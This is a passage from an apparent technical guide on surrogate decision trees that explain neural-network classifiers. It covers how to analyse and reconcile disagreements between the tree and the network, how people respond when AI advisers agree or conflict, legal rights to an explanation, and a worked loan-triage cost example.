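Another method is to train a separate tree to predict disagreement. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, present a version called DeltaXplainer, which has four steps:

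1. Pool the cases used to train the two models.
2. Run both models on every case and record whether they agree.
3. Fit a decision tree to those records, with a minimum number of cases in each leaf.
4. Keep the branches that predict disagreement, and merge repeated tests of one feature into a single range.

In a test on artificial loan data, DeltaXplainer compared a model with a version retrained after a fixed amount was added to the ages, salaries and education levels in part of the data. It produced four rules covering 6.4% of applicants. All four required a salary above 170,824.88, one required an age over 109 and another an age over 129. These ages are implausible for loan applicants, so an analyst reading the rules would soon suspect the data.

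The method works well when disagreements lie close together. On electricity-market data with an abrupt shift of this kind, an average of 7.5 rules caught 82% of the disagreements, and 86% of the cases they flagged were real disagreements. When the researchers added slight random noise instead, an average of two rules caught only 25% of the disagreements, and about half of the cases they flagged were real disagreements.

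Rules that only predict where two models disagree don't show what either model does there. Haldar, Saha and colleagues address this in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* with a joint tree that imitates both models. The models share the tests near the top, and the tree splits into a separate branch for each model only when one more test would perfectly separate the labels that one of them gives. A disagreement rule combines two paths, one for each model, that lead to different labels.

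On breast-cancer data, one such tree showed that a logistic regression and a random forest gave different labels when one measurement was between 116.05 and 118.85 and another was below 0.1. The first range is narrow, and a doctor might reasonably regard every patient who meets both conditions as a borderline case.

Across 13 data sets, joint trees needed an average of 21 rules, compared with 337 for two trees grown separately. The joint trees were about as precise but found roughly a quarter fewer of the disagreements. Results varied widely between pairs of models. For one pair trained on census incomes, the joint tree found 88% of the disagreements, and 96% of the cases it flagged were real disagreements. For one pair trained on home-equity loans, it found only 6% of the disagreements, and 25% of the cases it flagged were real, compared with 17% for flagging at random. Haldar and colleagues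 also compared joint trees with a single tree trained directly to predict disagreement. The joint trees scored better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Joint trees can reveal side effects of a repair to a model. In an advertising example, developers altered a model because it predicted too many sales to people who did not own their homes. The joint tree showed that, for non-homeowners younger than 25 or older than 34, the altered model predicted sales that the original had not.

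An analyst should test any such rules on cases not used to find them. If the rules fail, it is better to report that the disagreements have no short description than to add conditions until the rules fit. All of these methods also need features that a reader can understand, and Haldar and colleagues leave images and language as an open problem.

### Label errors, odd inputs and close calls

The formula for the teacher's share assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If a share e of the labels in the disagreement set is wrong at random, a teacher that is right in a share p of the disagreements will appear to be right in

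p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Random label errors pull each model's apparent share of correct answers on the disagreements towards one half, which makes the worse model look better than it is. For example, if the better model is right on a share p = 0.80 of the disagreements and a share e = 0.10 of the labels are wrong, it appears to be right on only 0.74. The person who rechecks the labels should not see either model's prediction. On a yes-or-no task, rechecking only the disagreements is enough to compare the two models, but measuring either model's accuracy also requires correct labels for the cases on which they agree.

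Dembinsky and colleagues note that people cannot confidently tell whether a surprising explanation comes from a faulty explanation method or a flawed model. Disagreements between teacher and student are easier to sort out, because the student's rule always misdescribes the teacher in these cases, and a verified label shows whether the teacher is wrong as well.

The analyst should also check the disagreements for impossible values, missing entries and combinations that rarely occur in the training data. If a data-entry fault caused them, the analyst should fix it and recount the disagreements. If real applicants will produce such inputs, the cases should stay in the count, because the student will be used to explain them too.

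Among ordinary inputs, many disagreements are likely to be close calls. Suppose a bank's models disagree on 60 of 1,000 applicants, and in 35 of those cases the teacher gives its label a probability below 0.6. A slight difference in the boundary between approval and refusal is enough to produce these 35, and the student, a small tree, is unlikely to reproduce the teacher's boundary exactly. If the teacher gives its label a probability above 0.9 in another 12, these deserve attention first. The student has probably left out something that strongly affects the teacher's predictions, or the teacher is badly overconfident. The true labels can help to show which. If the teacher is right in 11 of the 12, it is probably using real information that the student lacks.

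### Using a disagreement to improve a model

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, proved that if two models' probabilities differ substantially on many cases, true outcomes can always expose at least one of the models as wrong and improve it. Their procedure, Reconcile, needs two settings: ε, the smallest difference in probability that counts as a disagreement, and α, the share of inputs on which the user will tolerate one. It repeats these steps:

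1. Find the cases on which the models' probabilities differ by more than ε, and stop if their share is below α.
2. Divide them into cases where the first model gives the higher probability and cases where the second does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the actual share of positive outcomes.
4. Choose the model and group for which (the group's share of all cases) × (the gap)² is largest, and shift that model's predictions for the whole group by the gap.

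Suppose the bank has outcomes for 1,000 new applicants and sets ε at 0.2 and α at 0.05. For 100 of them, the teacher predicts a 0.80 chance of repaying and the student predicts 0.45. Their predictions differ by less than 0.2 for everyone else. Fifty-five of the 100 repay. The teacher is off by 0.25 and the student by 0.10, so the procedure lowers the teacher's prediction for this group to 0.55. (The published version rounds the shift slightly.) The teacher's Brier loss, averaged over all applicants, falls by 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625. The models now differ by 0.10 on the group, so the procedure stops.

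Counting correct labels would have favoured the teacher, even though its probabilities were worse. If the bank approves anyone with a probability above 0.5, the teacher approves all 100 and is right about 55, while the student refuses all 100 and is right about 45. The labels still conflict after the correction, because 0.55 leads to approval and 0.45 to refusal. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, mention an extension of the procedure that makes the resulting decisions agree as well.

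The proof is short. Within a group, one model's predictions are always more than ε above the other's, so their averages differ by more than ε. The actual rate cannot be within ε/2 of both. At least one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all inputs, so some correction must lower a model's Brier loss by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Rounding reduces this to αε²/16. The loss can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to stop after at most

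16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²)

rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' initial losses. At the end, the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of inputs.

These guarantees hold exactly if the user knows the true rates, and approximately if the user estimates them from a sample that neither model was trained on. Roth and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic terms, a sample on the order of 1/(α³ε²) cases is enough to bring disagreement below 2α. For the bank's settings that is 200,000 cases, which few analysts have.

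In practice, far fewer rounds may be enough. Behzad and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times with the same two settings, using pairs of similarly accurate models trained on data such as income, reoffending and credit records. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800, and disagreement on separate test cases nearly always fell to zero. The pairs combined decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and regressions, not deep networks and their students. The procedure uses only predictions, so it would run the same way on a teacher and a student, but their accuracies may differ more than those of the pairs tested.

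Behzad and colleagues also proved that if one model predicts well for a minority group, the other will not do much worse on it after reconciliation. This guarantee requires the group to make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. At the settings they used, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that is 97%, so the guarantee covers no minority. An analyst should measure the effect of every correction on each subgroup.

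Correcting a student in this way also makes its answers depend on the network it is supposed to explain, because somebody has to run both models and compare their probabilities to find out whether a new applicant belongs to the corrected group. Nobody could then work out the student's answer from the tree alone. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected model may no longer be of its original type. Correcting the teacher avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to measure the student's agreement with the new teacher.

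Models that have been reconciled can still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which somebody chose the rainy days at random in advance. Nobody can tell these worlds apart from rainfall records, and two forecasters who both say 50% will agree in either world, even though the rain in the second was already decided.

### Repairing or replacing

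Enlarging the student makes sense when the purpose is to explain the teacher and the disagreements fall in a few regions that an extra test or two could separate. If the larger student is no longer easy to read, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends adding readable summaries. A different kind of student may help more than a bigger one. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) studies trees that put a simple additive model in each leaf instead of a single label. Such a tree can follow a gradual effect that an ordinary tree would have to break into many steps. When the teacher is a random forest, another option, described in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), is to choose one representative tree from the forest. After any of these changes, the analyst needs fresh cases to measure the new agreement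 rate, because the disagreement set has already been used to design the student.

If no readable student matches the teacher in some region, the analyst can restrict the explanation to cases outside it. Suppose the models disagree on 6% of applicants, and a rule picks out 5% of applicants, with the models disagreeing on 80% of that group. Outside the group, they disagree on 2 of every 95 applicants, so the bank can report 97.9% agreement on 95% of applicants and offer no student explanation for the rest. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly advises reporting coverage and marking regions where a global student is unreliable. Staff must be able to apply the rule to new cases, and excluding the 5% is a poor solution if they are mostly from one disadvantaged group.

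If the student is right more often than the teacher in a region where they disagree, and a recheck has confirmed the labels, the teacher needs correcting. The analyst can apply Reconcile's shift or retrain the teacher with more cases from that region, then train a new student. Keeping the old teacher and presenting the more accurate student as its explanation would hide the teacher's fault from the people affected by its decisions.

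The remaining option, which is closest to Rudin's advice, is to discard the teacher and use the student in its place. The disagreement set shows how much accuracy would be lost. On heart disease, TREPAN's tree would misdiagnose about 8 more of the 303 patients than the network. But the network is right on 13 of the disagreements and the tree on 5, and this sample is too small to establish that the network is better. A hospital would need more cases, and would have to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

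Once the student makes the decisions, its agreement with the teacher no longer matters, and it should be compared with readable models trained directly on the true labels. TREPAN's heart-disease tree did better than such models, but the student in Eshbaugh's insurance example did worse, so an insurer that wanted a linear model should train one on actual costs and use neither the network nor its student.

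## What a user should do when the two models disagree

A doctor, loan officer or caseworker usually faces one case at a time and doesn't know the right answer. Past disagreements give only the odds that a model is right. On Craven and Shavlik's data sets, for example, the network was right in 60% to 73% of disagreements. The user still has to decide what to do and what to tell the person affected.

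### Withholding the student's reasons

When the student and the teacher make different predictions, nobody should present the student's reasons as the teacher's. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses an applicant, but the decision tree meant to explain the network approves the same person because they earn more than £30,000 and have no missed payments. Those are reasons for approval, so they can't explain the refusal, however often the two models agree on other applicants.

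Staff can follow this rule only if the software runs both models on every case and compares their labels before it displays anything. If the letter template always printed the tree's path, the bank would tell this applicant that it refused the loan because of a good income and a clean record. Reversing the tree's tests so that the letter cites a low income would be worse, because neither model supports that statement.

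Staff should also avoid searching for a student that gives the teacher's answer. Many small trees can match a network about equally well overall, so a search will often find one that refuses this applicant, but its label matches only because someone selected it for that. Even without such a search, a matching label makes the student's reasons only a possible explanation, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed how easily people trust an explanation that names the wrong features.

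The bank can still learn something true about the refusal by testing the network directly, without the student. For example, it can check whether the network would have approved the same application with £2,000 less debt. The altered application has to be realistic, as in any other intervention.

### Options for a live case

The user can report the teacher's decision without an explanation. This keeps the decision of the model that is usually more accurate, takes no time and avoids giving a false reason. It is acceptable when little is at stake, such as when a model sorts incoming letters by department. But a borrower who is refused a loan without an explanation has no way to spot a mistake in the file, and may be legally entitled to reasons.

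If a bank acts on the student's answer, the tree's path becomes the real reason for the decision. But the student is usually the less accurate model, and a bank that sides with the tree in every disagreement has replaced the network, since the two models give the same label on all other cases. For the same reason, always siding with the network leads to the same decisions the bank would have made without the tree. A disagreement can improve decisions only if the bank responds by considering something besides the two labels.

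One option is to have a person decide the case. A loan officer can call the applicant, learn that a missed payment happened during a hospital stay, and give the actual reasons for the decision. This costs money and delays the decision. The officer may also be less accurate than the network on such cases, or may accept whatever the screen shows.

The user can also gather more information, which is most useful when the file is incomplete or the decision is close. A doctor can order another blood test, and a loan officer can check a surprising income against a payslip. The extra check is worth its cost and risk only if some possible result would change the decision. Users shouldn't keep collecting information until the models agree, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. If neither model accepts the new information as an input, a person has to weigh it.

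### Fixed routing and hybrid models

An organisation can also decide in advance which model handles which cases. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses "hybrid model" to mean a readable model and an opaque model joined by a gate that sends each input to one of them. The Hybrid Rule Set in *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) is a simple version. It checks a case against positive rules, then negative rules, and passes it to the opaque model only if no rule applies.

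A bank might approve anyone whose debts are below a tenth of income and who has missed no payment in five years, refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past year, and leave everyone else to the network. If the rules cover 600 of 1,000 applicants, the bank can give those 600 the actual reason for their decision. Whether the network would have disagreed no longer matters, because it didn't make those decisions. The network still decides the other 400 cases, and those decisions remain opaque.

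The rules in a hybrid therefore do a different job from a student. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) makes this distinction for its own rules, which are an alternative to the opaque model and replace it on some inputs but are not meant to describe it. Developers can train the opaque part before or after the rules. In the experiments in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, a partly transparent hybrid did as well as an opaque model alone, and sometimes better. The suggested reason is that handing some inputs to a simple model makes the whole system less likely to fit noise.

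The gate has to choose between the tree and the network based on the features of the case. If a bank uses the tree whenever the models agree and the network whenever they don't, every decision is the same as if it had used the network alone. The bank also has to check which applicants the gate sends to each model, since a gate that sends mostly well-off applicants to the tree would leave poorer ones without reasons for the bank's decisions.

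### How much reassurance agreement gives

If the two models agree, a user may take this as a sign that the answer is right. How good a sign it is depends on how many mistakes they share. On a yes-or-no task, the earlier formula linking the agreement rate A to the teacher's accuracy a, the student's accuracy b and the share w of cases that both get right can be rearranged as

w = (A + a + b − 1)/2.

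Dividing by A gives the accuracy of both models on the cases where they agree:

(A + a + b − 1)/(2A).

(With more than two labels, this is the lowest possible value.) Here is the result for the accuracies and agreement rates that Craven and Shavlik published, along with the share of the network's mistakes on which the tree disagrees with it:

| Data set | Agreement | Network's accuracy, all cases | Network's accuracy, agreed cases | Network's mistakes that disagreement flags |
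|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 10% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 95.6% | 60% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 42% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 17% |

When the heart-disease tree agrees with the network, a doctor learns almost nothing about whether the diagnosis is right. On promoters, the two models agree less often, but their agreement is much better evidence that a prediction is right, because the tree repeats fewer of the network's mistakes.

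Advisers who err independently would be far more useful as a check. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), two independent advisers with the same accuracy p disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of yes-or-no questions. Someone who observes a disagreement rate δ can therefore work backwards to

p = (1 + √(1 − 2δ))/2.

A clinic that applied this to the heart-disease models, with δ = 0.059, would conclude that both are 97% accurate, although neither reaches 85%. An independent adviser as accurate as the tree would disagree with the network on 28% of patients, and the network would be right for 96% of the patients on whom they agreed.

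A model that closely copies the network is a weak second opinion, even if it is a good candidate explanation. A clinic that wants to check the network's answer needs a doctor who hasn't seen that answer, or a model built from different data.

### How people respond to agreement and conflict

Showing agreement can make people less careful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced. Everyone received advice from an AI system, and half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. The researchers picked the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

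| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagree, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as evidence, although it wasn't, and so caught fewer of the system's mistakes. Seeing disagreement had no effect. The figures for wrong advice are based on only eight cars of each kind, and both verdicts came from the same underlying model. Still, agreement from the heart-disease tree is nearly as uninformative as it was in this experiment, so a notice that "the tree agrees" could mislead doctors in the same way. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, provided that conflict predicts mistakes.

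Other experiments found that conflict does change behaviour, for better and worse. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on predicting incomes, reoffending and whether somebody would want a second date. Each adviser was a decision tree with 70% accuracy, and participants answered before and after seeing the advice. In the income task with three trees, the results were:

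| | All three trees agree | One tree dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |
| Switched to the correct answer when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |

Dissent reduced over-reliance (following wrong advice) but increased under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Participants also became less confident. When five trees split three to two, seeing the advice no longer improved accuracy, and a teacher and student that disagree have no majority at all.

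An earlier study, Lu, Wang and Yin's *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), found the same trade-off. In it, 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive, with help from a model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw another person's opinion. A conflicting opinion made participants less likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong, so over-reliance fell, under-reliance rose and accuracy did not change significantly. Decisions took longer when the opinions often conflicted with the model.

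A follow-up with 516 people labeled some of the second opinions as coming from another AI model and found a similar pattern. The opinions still came from people, so this tested the effect of the label, not of a second model. In two of the four versions, accuracy was significantly lower than with no second opinion. In a third experiment, people could request the second opinion. Those who did relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the model. That comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to ask.

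In the experiment closest to the teacher-student case, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023, *Dissenting Explanations*) used a linear model and a neural network that both detected fake hotel reviews. All 178 participants saw the linear model's predictions for 20 reviews, 8 of them wrong. Some also saw the neural network's opposite prediction, with the words that supported it. These participants followed significantly fewer of the wrong predictions than people who saw only the linear model's explanation, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Showing evidence for and against from the linear model alone reduced over-reliance less, so extra reading does not fully explain the benefit. But the two models disagreed on every review in the test, whereas a user of a good student would see a conflict only occasionally.

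None of these experiments used a student trained to copy its teacher. Such a student rarely disagrees with its teacher, and its users have probably heard that it explains the teacher, so they might dismiss a conflict as a glitch or lose trust in both models. An organisation can test how its staff react by giving them past cases with known outcomes, showing half the staff both predictions and the rest only the teacher's.

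### Whether the reviewer adds an independent judgement

Referring a disagreement to a person helps only if that person does more than endorse a model's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the size of the drop may differ in ordinary practice.

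Adding an explanation may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Users' habits may also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists disagreed with an AI system much less often after its first two years in use, but did not establish why. They may have learned when to trust it, begun checking less carefully, or responded to pressure to agree.

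Some experts give a model's score little weight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. For each application, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet a more favourable score barely affected the chance of admission. The officers had essays and references to judge and treated the score as a rough guide. They weren't shown that the models disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if they had known.

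A sensible precaution is to have the reviewer study the file and record a judgement before seeing either model's answer. The bank can then count how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

Reviews also take up time that automation was supposed to save. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports on a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI. This halved independent human readings and preserved cancer detection, but 38% more cases needed someone to settle a conflict. In another evaluation, the increase was 11%, and total human readings fell by 41%. A student would probably cause fewer conflicts, because it is a copy of its teacher and these were two separate readers.

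### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

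It is less clear whether a borrower can already use this right. According to Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 stands, but the Omnibus postpones some duties and some categories of system. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so the date it starts to apply to credit is debatable. A lender should check the amended dates or act as though the right already applies.

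EU data-protection law has its own right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions such as credit assessments. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which involved an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the organisation claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judgment stands, though the European Commission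 has since proposed changes to the regulation.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025 and proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, so lenders should rely on the current text rather than older summaries.

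None of these texts mentions students or agreement rates, so how they apply to students has to be inferred. All three concern the decision that the organisation actually made. If the bank refused an applicant whom the tree would have approved, the tree doesn't contain the main elements of the refusal, the principles the bank applied or the factors that counted against the applicant, however high its average agreement with the network. A tree that also refuses the applicant may still give a legally wrong reason, such as a reminder letter when the network used only the missed payment.

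A bank that is required to give reasons can withhold the student's reasons to avoid making a false statement, but it must still give the applicant true reasons. It can test the network directly on the applicant's file, let an officer make the decision and report the officer's reasons, or decide such cases by readable rules. If it can do none of these, it shouldn't use the network for decisions that require reasons.

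### A triage of 1,000 applications

Suppose a bank's network is 90% accurate, the tree that copies it is 88% accurate, and they agree on 94% of applications. Out of 1,000 applications, the formulas give:

| | Models agree | Models disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Network right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Tree right | 860 | 20 | 880 |

The network is right on 91.5% of the applications where the two models agree and 67% of those where they disagree. The bank accepts the decisions the models agree on and sends the 60 disagreements to a loan officer. Each review takes half an hour and costs £20, so all 60 take 30 hours and cost £1,200. A wrong decision costs the bank £400 on average.

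| Policy | Wrong decisions | Cost of mistakes | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the network | 100 | £40,000 | £0 | £40,000 |
| Always follow the tree | 120 | £48,000 | £0 | £48,000 |
| Review conflicts, officer right on 80% | 92 | £36,800 | £1,200 | £38,000 |
| Review conflicts, officer always accepts the network's answer | 100 | £40,000 | £1,200 | £41,200 |

Review saves £2,000 if the officer is right on 80% of the conflicts, and wastes £1,200 if the officer merely follows the network. In general, reviewing conflicts pays if

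(officer's accuracy − network's accuracy) × cost of a mistake > cost of a review,

where both accuracies refer to the disputed applications. Here the officer has to be right on more than 72% of them. The bank can't measure this from its refusals, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It has to test officers on past loans with known outcomes.

The triage misses 80 mistakes because both models make them. Sixty agreed applications chosen at random would contain about 5 mistakes by the network, compared with 20 among the 60 conflicts, so reviewing conflicts is a better use of the officer's time. But the bank should still review a small random sample of agreed applications, since an officer would otherwise never see the mistakes in them.

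The bank should also compare this triage with one based on the network's own confidence. It can check the 60 in every 1,000 past applications on which the network was least confident. If the network got 24 of those 60 wrong, its confidence picks out doubtful cases better than the tree does, and the tree is useful only as a possible explanation.

The reasons the bank gives a refused applicant depend on whether the two models agreed. If the application was one of the 60 conflicts, the letter gives the officer's reasons. If both models refused it, the letter can give the tree's reasons only if interventions have confirmed that the network relies on the same features. Otherwise, the bank has to test the network on the applicant's own file. That testing adds to the work of the triage, and so does any fall in agreement. If a new loan product lowers agreement to 90%, the officer will have 100 conflicts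 to review instead of 60, which takes 50 hours.
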